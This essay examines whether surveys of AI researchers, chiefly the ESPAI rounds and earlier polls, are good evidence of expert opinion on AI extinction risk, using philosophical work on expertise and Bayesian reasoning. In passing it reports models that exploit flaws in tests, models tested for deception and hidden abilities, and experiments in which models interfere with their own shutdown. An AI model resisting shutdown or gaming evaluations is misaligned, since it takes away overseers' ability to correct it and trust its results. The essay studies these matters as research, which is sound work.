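# Whether surveys of AI researchers are evidence of expert opinion on AI safety

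## How surveys of AI researchers entered the debate on AI risk

Since the early 2010s, several groups have surveyed artificial intelligence (AI) researchers about the future of the technology, including how likely it is to cause human extinction. Campaigners and journalists quote the answers as expert opinion. Critics object that most of the people who answer do no research on the dangers of AI, so they may be little better able to judge this question than any other educated person. The surveys matter more because nobody has a track record of predicting catastrophes from advanced AI, and a survey at least provides a number to quote.

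In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that building AI far more capable than humans, with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. The book's website has a page called *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which opens with a 2022 survey of 738 attendees of two leading academic conferences, 48% of whom saw at least a 10% chance that the outcome of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The page then gives the personal estimates of famous scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, puts the risk above 50%, and Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, puts it at around 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares dislike trading such numbers and do not claim that they are close to the truth, but they still want the reader to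 hear "experts throughout the field reporting that we're facing a genuine emergency".

Some of the details are wrong. The 738 respondents had published papers at the two conferences but had not necessarily attended them, and only 559 answered the question that produced the 48%. The question also depended on the assumption that machines would one day outdo humans at every task, a condition the website leaves out. When the organisers put the same question to a larger group in 2023, the share fell to 38%. These details don't weaken the argument much, since 38% of a research field is still a great many people. The main problem is the word "experts", because several of the scientists on the page, such as Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks, work mainly on making AI safe, while few of the survey's respondents do.

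### Safety research and the rest of the field

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm from systems that escape human control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on their 2022 and 2023 surveys, counts as safety research any AI work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems". It excludes safety gains that are a by-product of making systems more capable. Safety research includes looking inside a language model to find out why it gives the answers it gives, testing whether it will deceive its users and, on the policy side, working out when a company should hold a model back.

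An AI researcher is anyone who publishes or works in AI or in machine learning, the branch of the field in which programs learn from data. Most of them work on problems other than AI safety, such as recognising objects in photographs, cutting the cost of training, proving that an algorithm settles on an answer, or getting a robot to fold laundry. Conferences typically accept a paper because its method beats earlier ones on a shared test, or because it contains a new proof about the method. A researcher can build a distinguished career this way without forming a view on whether people could control a system much cleverer than themselves.

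The two groups overlap little for that reason, and also because the safety field is small and young. A question in the 2023 survey provides a rough upper bound on the share of respondents who are safety specialists. AI Impacts, the research project that runs the survey, asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 10.3% chose the top answer, that this had been "a particular interest" of theirs. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the project's leader, Katja Grace, reasons that practically every safety specialist would choose that answer, so specialists can hardly make up much more than a tenth of the sample. The real share is probably well below that, since many people are interested in subjects they don't work on.

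### The first dispute

The dispute over who counts as an expert is older than that survey. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups to learn what people in the field thought about machines that match or exceed human ability, a prospect that some took seriously and others dismissed as science fiction. The groups were attendees of a conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities), members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 170 of the 549 people replied.

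The median respondent gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence, a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, would exist by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance that it would exist by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence, far beyond human ability in nearly everything, to follow within 30 years. On average, they saw about a one-in-three chance that this would be bad or extremely bad for humanity, including an 18% chance of existential catastrophe, the worst outcome listed.

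The 18% average combines groups that gave different answers. People from the general-intelligence conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24% on average. The most-cited authors put it at 8%, and the Greek association's members at 6%. Most of the replies behind the 18% came from people who had chosen to attend a conference on the theory of AI or on machines with general intelligence.

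Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the survey to many more readers. In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, objected to it in *MIT Technology Review*. He thought that its respondents, who included conference audiences and members of a Greek national society, did not represent the field well. He instead polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are chosen for lasting contributions to the subject. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought it would arrive. Of 193 fellows, 80 answered. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups, for a total of 92.5%, and his article ran under a headline denying that the experts think superintelligent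 AI is a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook and himself an AAAI fellow, replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, but not whether it would be dangerous. Someone who expects it in 50 years may still think it very dangerous, and may want to start work now because the problem is hard. Dafoe and Russell also cited the responses of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the group to which Etzioni's criticism least applied. More than half of the respondents in that group had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher.

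Dafoe and Russell were plainly right on the main point, and even the dates in the two polls hardly conflict. Two thirds of the fellows chose "more than 25 years", which from 2016 means after 2041. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey expected human-level machines in the 2040s and superintelligence up to three decades later, so would most likely have chosen the same answer. Etzioni's complaint about the sample was better than his poll, though, because the 18% did depend on who was asked.

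The two sides counted different people as experts. Müller and Bostrom used a broad definition that included philosophers and enthusiasts of artificial general intelligence. Etzioni meant people whom the field had honoured for their work in it. Dafoe and Russell based their argument on the field's most-cited authors. By the end, both sides were treating distinction in AI research as enough to make someone an expert, and neither addressed whether it qualifies a person to judge the dangers of AI.

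### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

During that exchange, AI Impacts was running the first round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which has become the standard source. It repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace (2017) explained the motive in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*. Quotations from well-known people had shown that worry about AI was no longer a fringe view, but they could not show how common it was, so she wanted to see the distribution of opinion.

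ESPAI uses a fixed rule to decide who counts as an expert. Grace's team writes to every author it can reach who published in the previous year at certain leading venues. Up to 2022 these were two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. The rule applies whatever the paper was about, and nobody has to decide who is eminent, so a doctoral student with one accepted paper counts for as much as a Turing Award winner.

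In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part. It is still unclear how closely the 15% who answered resemble the rest. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and respondents received $50.

The possibility of catastrophe came up twice in ESPAI. All respondents received a question about high-level machine intelligence, which ESPAI defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

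Later each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, by random draw. The first asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction", or else a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second kept that outcome but named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the first again with a time limit, "within the next 100 years". None of the three told respondents to assume anything about what machines would be able to do. Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

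| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median in the third row is twice the median in the second. This is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent need have contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently had some effect on the answers.

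The outcome also covers more than extinction. A respondent who expects people to live comfortably while machines permanently make every important decision could count that as permanent disempowerment. Grace included such cases deliberately because she was interested in anything that would effectively be the end of humanity. In AI Impacts' account of the methods, she concedes that a summary mentioning only extinction can mislead, and that there is some evidence respondents put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction.

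The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, which had 352 respondents. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The median for "extremely good" was 20% in 2016 and 10% in both later rounds. A separate 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, by Zhang and colleagues, found a median of 2% for the extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), the ESPAI organisers' first announcement of that year's results, cites this lower figure.

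Both camps can cite the 2023 answers in support of their views. Those who are alarmed can point to the 58% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and the 70% who thought society should give safety research a higher priority than it does, up from 49% in 2016. Respondents also read an argument by Russell that a highly capable system will pursue the goal people give it exactly as stated, even if they would not want the result. More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

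Some results were reassuring. Most respondents (68%) thought good results were more likely than bad ones, and 55% attributed people's concerns about future risks from AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents did not, on the whole, think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Of eleven worrying scenarios for the next thirty years, a powerful system with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share of respondents who thought it deserved extreme concern. False information, authoritarian control and economic inequality were among the scenarios that ranked higher.

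Both sets of figures come from the same group of respondents, and often from the same person. Of those who leaned towards a good outcome, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. These answers are consistent, because a person can expect a good outcome and still find a 5% chance of disaster alarming. Headlines that describe researchers only as optimistic, or only as afraid of extinction, leave out half of what they answered.

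Grace and her colleagues are more careful about what the survey proves than many of the people who quote it. They write that their respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may know little about the non-technical forces that will shape the technology. Grace gives two reasons for asking them anyway. The first is that people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. That claim was about researchers' opinions, so the survey disproves it regardless of what the respondents know about safety. The second is that every policy on AI rests on somebody's guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is deciding. This second reason holds only if the respondents are better informed about the danger, and not just about machine learning. The website of *If Anyone Builds It,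 Everyone Dies* relies on the same assumption.

### The newest surveys

AI Impacts has now published the 2024 round of ESPAI. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The organisers call it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which cannot be right if 2,778 people took part in 2023. The 2023 survey still has the most respondents, and its results also appear in a peer-reviewed article.

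In November 2026, the online newspaper Digital Journal published *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which covered a different survey. Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. This figure comes from a press report, not the survey itself, and is weak evidence unless readers know who ran the survey, whom they invited and how many replied.

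If this result holds up, it would be a marked change from 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. Only 35% preferred a slower pace, most of them "somewhat slower", and 39% preferred a faster one. The events of the three years since could explain a swing of that size, but so could a different sample or a different question. The 2023 options ranged from "much slower" to "much faster" and did not include stopping.

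## The argument from expert opinion and its premises

Anyone who quotes ESPAI to show that AI is dangerous is making an argument from expert opinion, the inference that a claim is more likely to be true because experts on the subject believe it. Everyone has to rely on such arguments, and a patient who takes antibiotics on a doctor's advice does so reasonably. So although logic textbooks long listed the argument as a fallacy, under the name "appeal to authority", philosophers have tried to work out when it is a good one.

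### Walton's six questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion: a source is an expert in a subject that includes a certain claim; the source asserts the claim; therefore the claim is true. He regards the argument as defeasible, meaning that a listener may reasonably accept the conclusion for now but must give it up if a good objection appears. Walton supplies six questions for finding objections. When a critic asks one, the argument lapses until somebody answers the question adequately.

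| Walton's question | What it means | The answer for ESPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is the source as an expert? | Every respondent had recently published at a leading AI venue |
| Field | Is the source an expert in the field the claim belongs to? | Disputed |
| Opinion | What did the source say that implies the claim? | A probability, typically 5% or 10% |
| Trustworthiness | Is the source personally reliable? | Hard to check, since readers see totals and not individuals |
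| Consistency | Do other experts agree? | Respondents differ widely among themselves |
| Backup evidence | Does the source have evidence for the claim? | Mostly unknown, since few respondents had to give reasons |

The dispute over the surveys is mainly about the field question. Walton makes the field part of his first premise, so anyone who cites the survey can fairly be expected to defend that premise. The opinion question gets less attention than it should. A researcher who answers 5% is 95% confident that the catastrophe will not happen. Thousands of such answers support the claim that the chance is about 5%, which is alarming enough, but they are not a prediction of catastrophe.

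Walton also uses the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two ways of attacking an argument. A rebutter is a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an undercutter is a reason to think the premises don't support the conclusion. For example, if a box looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on the box undercuts that reason, although the box may still be red. The objection that most respondents do no safety research is an undercutter. If the objection succeeds, the survey is not evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe, so a critic who concludes that the danger is small needs a separate argument.

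### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Walton's scheme suits a listener hearing from one expert. On AI, eminent experts contradict each other. Hinton puts the chance of catastrophe above one half, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with him, dismisses the fear. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) listed five kinds of evidence a layperson could use to choose between experts who disagree: the arguments each gives, the number of other experts who agree with each, third parties' appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and their track records.

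Laypeople have trouble judging experts' arguments because many of the premises are technical. Goldman suggests watching how the experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more, although a polished speaker can give the same impression without greater knowledge. ESPAI provides a head count and a credential for each person counted, but no evidence of this kind, because its respondents don't encounter each other's objections.

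Goldman also treats credentials as a form of agreement, because established members of a field certify newcomers who have mastered the methods those members consider fundamental. A paper at NeurIPS therefore certifies skill in machine learning, but its reviewers had no reason to check whether its author understood how people might lose control of a highly capable system.

To illustrate bias, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. People on both sides of the AI debate also have financial interests. Most AI researchers earn their living from the technology, while safety specialists' jobs depend on the belief that it needs to be made safe. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole discipline, because a layperson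 who consults more of its members will only encounter the same bias.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence because a layperson can check them without becoming an expert. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others do not. This test is useless for human extinction, since nobody would be alive to check the predictions. The nearest substitute is how well AI researchers have predicted smaller things, such as when a program would first manage a certain task, but success at that might not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

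*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a recent reply to Goldman and his successors, argues that assessing the people who testify will not reliably lead a layperson to a better justified judgement. This doubt seems well founded for surveys about AI. Of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, three are missing or mixed, and the other two, numbers and credentials, help only if the credentials are in the right subject.

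### The survey argument in five premises

People who cite the surveys rarely spell out the whole argument. With its missing steps filled in, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The respondents are experts in some field.
2. The question of whether advanced AI would be catastrophic falls within that field.
3. The respondents' answers are considered judgements.
4. The respondents represent the field.
5. Judgement in that field tracks the truth on questions of this kind.

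Therefore the risk is real, and probably about as large as the respondents say.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, although many of ESPAI's respondents were early in their careers. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years. If the premise were false, ESPAI would be an opinion poll of people with no special knowledge.

If premise 2 is false, the respondents have real expertise, but it does not help them answer the question. A cardiologist's opinion on whether a patient needs surgery deserves much more deference than her opinion on whether the hospital where she works will go bankrupt. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts pass judgement outside their competence. In Goldman's strong sense, an expert has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. His weak sense requires only thorough knowledge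 of the existing evidence and of what prominent workers in the field make of it, even if the person's own conclusions are wrong. A machine-learning researcher who has never read the arguments about AI safety is not an expert on it even in the weak sense. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

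Premise 3 matters because expertise improves an answer only if the expert applies it. A chess grandmaster who glances at a position for a second may miss something they would find in an hour. ESPAI takes about 15 minutes and covers many topics besides extinction. If respondents chose their numbers on the spot, the survey recorded first impressions, and the field may not have had a settled opinion.

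The failure of premise 4 would weaken the argument less. The respondents would still be experts, and their opinions would still be some evidence. But a reader could no longer infer what AI researchers in general think, because those who didn't respond might disagree.

Premise 5 can be false even when all the others are true. Suppose a pollster asks a representative sample of astrologers whether a certain marriage will last, and each of them spends a week on the chart. They are experts in astrology, and astrologers consider the question part of their field. The poll would accurately measure what astrologers believe, but it would provide no evidence about whether the marriage will last. Unlike astrology, AI research produces things that work, but success at building today's systems does not guarantee success at foreseeing what much more capable systems will do to the world.

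The philosopher Moti Mizrahi thinks that something like premise 5 fails for experts in general. He argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that studies show expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that experts suffer from much the same biases as everyone else. Walton replies that Mizrahi has attacked a stripped-down version of the argument ("an expert says so, therefore it is so"), and that a listener who asks the critical questions will do better than one who simply trusts or distrusts the expert. This reply is a better defence of listening to doctors than of the survey argument, because the long-run effect of machines that do not yet exist is extremely uncertain, and because none of Walton's six questions is directly about how often the expert has been right before.

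The opposite argument, that AI must be safe because the people who build it are not worried, depends on the same five premises. A critic who rejects the surveys because AI researchers are not qualified to judge safety cannot then cite those researchers' lack of worry as evidence that AI is safe.

### Three conclusions that a survey might support

In the argument so far, the conclusion is that the risk is real. People also use the surveys to support two weaker claims, that AI researchers as a group hold a certain view and that worry about catastrophe extends beyond a fringe.

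A claim about what the field believes needs only premises 3 and 4 and the fact that respondents belong to the field. Their competence is irrelevant, just as a pollster who wants to know how dentists will vote does not need them to understand economics. The claim is hard to support because most of the researchers invited did not answer. In 2023, AI Impacts invited some 20,000 researchers, and about 1,020 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If everyone who did not answer would have given a lower figure, the true share among those invited is about 5%. If they would all have given 10% or more, it is about 92%. Both extremes are absurd, but narrowing the range requires some reason to think that respondents resemble the rest.

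Showing that concern is not confined to a fringe requires much less. A thousand published AI researchers is a lot of people, even if none of the others share their concern. Since 5% of a field could still be called a fringe, the argument needs a weak version of premise 4, but the respondents need only resemble their colleagues very roughly, and they don't have to be right.

The argument from expert opinion does not require a survey. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander answered articles claiming that genuine AI researchers, unlike Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, were not worried. He listed prominent researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk or about machines soon overtaking humans, including Stuart Russell and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The list was slightly padded, because not everyone who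 expects machines to take over fears it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the list, welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. Still, a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that no real expert is concerned. The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023 for a similar purpose. The statement is a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, and its organisers wanted to publicise that a growing number of experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously.

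AI Impacts rests its case mainly on this modest claim, the first of Grace's two reasons for surveying researchers. Anyone who cites AI researchers' supposed calm as reassurance already assumes that they are good judges, and the survey shows only that they did not express that calm. This is a case for investigating the danger seriously. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and would often prefer that people respond with more careful analysis than act on the exact numbers. Grace and colleagues still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to guess.

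The conclusion that the risk is real depends on all five premises, but writers often draw it without mentioning them. Michael Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, asks readers to imagine boarding a plane when five Dreamliners crash every day, and writes that Australians already face this level of risk from AI, "according to expert forecasters". His experts are forecasters rather than AI researchers in general, so it is forecasters who have to satisfy premise 2. But the comparison still treats an opinion about the future, which depends on the forecasters' judgement, as if it were a statistic calculated from recorded crashes.

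### How far a survey should move a reader

The premises can hold to different degrees, so a reader may want to know how much a survey should change their mind. Probability theory gives a way to work this out. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) rebuilds the argument from expert opinion as a probability model in which the source's expertise and trustworthiness are variables. In two experiments, the model broadly matched people's ratings of how convincing such arguments were.

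Suppose that a reader starts out 10% confident that the risk from AI is serious, meaning that a full and careful analysis would put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent or more. Then the reader learns that over a third of surveyed researchers give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the survey = odds before × (probability of this result if the risk is serious ÷ probability of this result if it is not).

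The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A confidence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the result had a probability of 0.8 if the risk is serious and 0.5 if it is not. The ratio is then 1.6, which raises the odds to 1.6 to 9 and the reader's confidence to about 15%. If the second probability is 0.2 instead, the ratio is 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 9 and confidence to about 31%.

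The dispute over competence is largely about that second number. Critics suspect that researchers who know little about safety would have given similar answers even if AI were harmless, because films, headlines and the wording of the question had suggested extinction to them. Defenders think that if AI were harmless, most people who understand the technology would have noticed and said so. Ignorance could also lower the first number, because ignorant researchers might overlook a real danger. Nobody can measure either probability, but writing them down clarifies the disagreement.

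The same numbers also determine what the reader should have concluded if the researchers had turned out not to be worried:

| Probability of a worried survey if the risk is not serious | Confidence after a worried survey | Confidence after an unworried survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 3% |

In every row, the starting confidence is 10%, and the probability that the survey finds researchers worried if the risk is serious is 0.8. The top row represents someone who thinks the answers are unrelated to the truth and should therefore ignore the survey whatever the result. Anyone who treats researchers' worry as evidence of danger has to accept that a lack of worry would have been evidence of safety. Campaigners on both sides could ask whether they would have accepted the opposite result.

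### When more agreement adds nothing

Goldman explains why the likelihood ratio need not be very large even with 2,778 respondents. An extra opinion counts as evidence only if the person holding it had some chance of noticing a mistake. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a listener who has heard the guru learns nothing more by polling them. Polling someone who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time also adds nothing if that person is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman therefore denies that creationists would deserve more belief than evolutionary scientists if there were more of them.

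People can duplicate each other's opinions without having met. In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken from its strut. The method is right 90% of the time, and none of them ever misapplies it. If they all judge a bird to be male, a listener should be 90% confident that it is, just as if only one of them had spoken, because anyone could have predicted that the rest would agree.

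The spread of AI researchers' answers shows that they are less uniform than that. But they read the same news and hear the same famous colleagues, and many of them may use the same rule of thumb, such as that alarm about new technology is usually overblown. In the example above, a second group of researchers who reached the same result would raise the reader's confidence from 15% to about 22% if they had reached it independently, but would leave it at 15% if they had taken their views from the first group. Similarly, a respondent who checked Russell's argument for flaws and found none adds something to Russell's own opinion, while one who saw Hinton on television and adopted his number adds nothing to Hinton's, though both respondents may have given the same figure in the survey.

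## Which expertise a question about AI safety calls for

The survey argument works only if machine-learning researchers are trained to answer questions about the danger of advanced AI (premise 2). Their training covers part of what these questions involve. Several things would have to go wrong before AI could destroy or disempower humanity, some concerning how people train and test models and others concerning companies, governments and the public.

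### Trespassing and hybrid questions

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested these claims and rejected them. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) uses Pauling as his first example of an epistemic trespasser, an expert who makes judgments outside their competence.

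Ballantyne defines a field by its questions, so a field may be much narrower than a university subject. An expert in the field has enough evidence to answer those questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret the evidence well. Experts can still be wrong, as Newton often was, and they can say that a question is open. So AI researchers can count as experts on AI risk without being able to predict the future, but they have to know the existing evidence.

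Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if a good answer needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on what killed the dinosaurs. ESPAI's question about human extinction is also hybridized, so anyone who answers it from a single field, whether machine learning or political science, is trespassing. By this standard, nearly everyone who has given a numerical estimate of the risk is a trespasser, including most safety specialists.

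Ballantyne thinks that people who realise they are trespassing should become less confident unless they have a good defence. One defence is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. An AI researcher who regards safety research as science fiction would say this. Ballantyne accepts this defence when the other field is astrology, but he warns that outsiders are poor at recognising worthless fields and usually have to study one before they can dismiss it. Another defence is that the evidence from one's own field settles the question, but then it is hard to explain why well-informed people still disagree.

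He expects the most common defence to be that skills carry over from one field to another. Psychologists have tested this. In a classic experiment, boys fired BB guns at an underwater target, and those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. In another study, historians who did not specialise in American history interpreted conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington better than high-school students did, though specialists did better still. Skills seem to help less the further the new subject is from the old one. An AI researcher's experience should therefore help in judging an experiment on whether a model hides its abilities, but not in judging whether two rival governments would agree to slow down.

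ESPAI's respondents may have done nothing wrong. Ballantyne objects to confident opinions outside one's field, not to thinking about the question, and a respondent who typed 5% because the form required a number may have had little confidence in it. Often the person quoting the figure adds the confidence. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that expert witnesses who go outside their field are trespassing even if they tell the court that they are not speaking as experts. Grace and colleagues give a similar disclaimer when they warn that their respondents are not experts in forecasting, but people who quote the results tend to leave it out.

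Others are less strict. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, although they must also know when to defer and to whom. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to draw the boundaries of expertise, which is a good question to ask about a field as young as AI safety. If only people who study AI catastrophe for a living count as experts on it, the definition excludes everyone who looked at the subject and decided that it was not worth a career.

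### Contributory and interactional expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) classify expertise by what a person can do with it. Someone with contributory expertise knows enough to add to a field's research. Someone with interactional expertise can discuss the research intelligently with the people who do it, but could not do it themselves. Collins gained interactional expertise himself by spending years among physicists who were searching for gravitational waves.

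Expertise does not depend on formal qualifications. In 1986, radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and government scientists had to decide what to do about the sheep. The local farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills, and they had long kept sheep near a nuclear plant. Collins and Evans credit them with contributory expertise that in some respects exceeded the scientists'. To combine the two kinds of knowledge, the scientists only had to learn enough about farming to understand the farmers, but they were reluctant to do so.

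Collins and Evans give much less authority to scientists who comment on subjects near their own. In a scientific dispute, they give special authority to the "core-set", the people whose experiments or theories bear directly on it, who may number only a dozen. On technical questions of public concern, they treat other scientists as "indistinguishable from the citizenry". They observe that scientists just outside the core-set tend to be more certain than those inside it, because those outside hear only a simplified account of the dispute. On this view, most of ESPAI's respondents were answering as members of the public.

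That goes too far, because Collins and Evans also describe "referred expertise", which the manager of a large scientific project has if they once did research in a related science. Such managers could not do their staff's work, but they know from experience what such work involves. Most AI researchers are in a similar position with respect to safety research. They may never have tested a model for deception, but they have trained models, misread their own results and learned which experiments to trust.

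Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, finds the distinction fruitful but criticizes Collins and Evans for defining its terms vaguely and inconsistently. The distinction is also limited here because nobody has contributory expertise in controlling a system that outdoes humans at everything. People can have contributory expertise in testing today's models, but nobody has ever had to control such a system.

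### Five questions in one

Ballantyne suggests that experts facing a hybrid question can limit themselves to the parts in their own field. The question "Will advanced AI cause an extinction-level outcome?" has at least five parts. The last column of the table is a rough judgement.

| Part of the question | Who has relevant knowledge | How much of it is machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| How capable will AI systems become? | AI researchers, chip engineers, economists who study investment | Most |
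| What goals will training produce? | AI researchers, safety specialists, philosophers and cognitive scientists who study what it is to have a goal | Most of the evidence, less of the theory |
| Can people detect and correct bad goals? | Safety specialists, security experts, psychologists who study how people supervise machines | About half |
| How will companies and states deploy the systems? | Economists, political scientists, lawyers, military analysts | Little |
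| How will society respond? | Historians, sociologists, regulators, emergency planners | Almost none |

The parts overlap. Capability depends partly on how much money investors will spend, and detection depends partly on whether a company gives its testers enough time before a release. Ballantyne finds the same problem with free will, where even the narrower questions philosophers retreat to need evidence from other fields.

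The non-technical parts of the question can change the answer a lot. Suppose that a researcher sees an 80% chance that AI systems will become capable enough to overpower humanity. If they do, she sees a 40% chance that training will give them goals that lead them to try, and then a 50% chance that their developers will fail to notice and correct this. Together, these give 16%. She knows little about politics, so she guesses 50% for the chance that somebody deploys such a system widely, and 50% for the chance that society then fails to contain it, which brings her final answer to 4%. If she had guessed 20% for each of the last two, her answer would have been 0.6%, and if she had guessed 80%, about 10%. The largest answer is sixteen times the smallest, although her technical views are the same in each case.

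In the same calculation, the product of the probabilities cannot be larger than any one of them. So if a machine learning researcher could show that training almost never produces dangerous goals, this route to catastrophe would be very unlikely whatever governments did. No finding in machine learning could show by itself that the risk is high, because the risk also depends on deployment and on society's response. Showing that the risk is low can therefore require narrower expertise than showing that it is high, provided that the researcher has evidence about the part in question. But this applies only to loss of control. People could also use an obedient AI system to build weapons, and ESPAI's broadest question about extinction included that possibility.

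### The case for AI researchers

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, write that AI researchers are "well placed to highlight new risks" because they are close to the technology. Researchers have seen many models fail. They know that a model can get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test, that training a model to do one thing can change how it does others, and that a result may vanish when someone repeats the experiment on a larger model. People who have only read about AI tend to overreact to demonstrations, whether impressive or frightening.

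Safety research has also moved closer to the work of AI researchers. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the claim that an AI system would resist being switched off rested on reasoning about ideal agents. Researchers can now give a language model a task, tell it that it is about to be shut down, and count how often it interferes with the shutdown. Whether such a result is alarming depends on how the researchers worded the instructions, how the developer trained the model, and whether the effect survives small changes to the set-up. Any competent AI researcher can investigate these things, unlike many philosophers.

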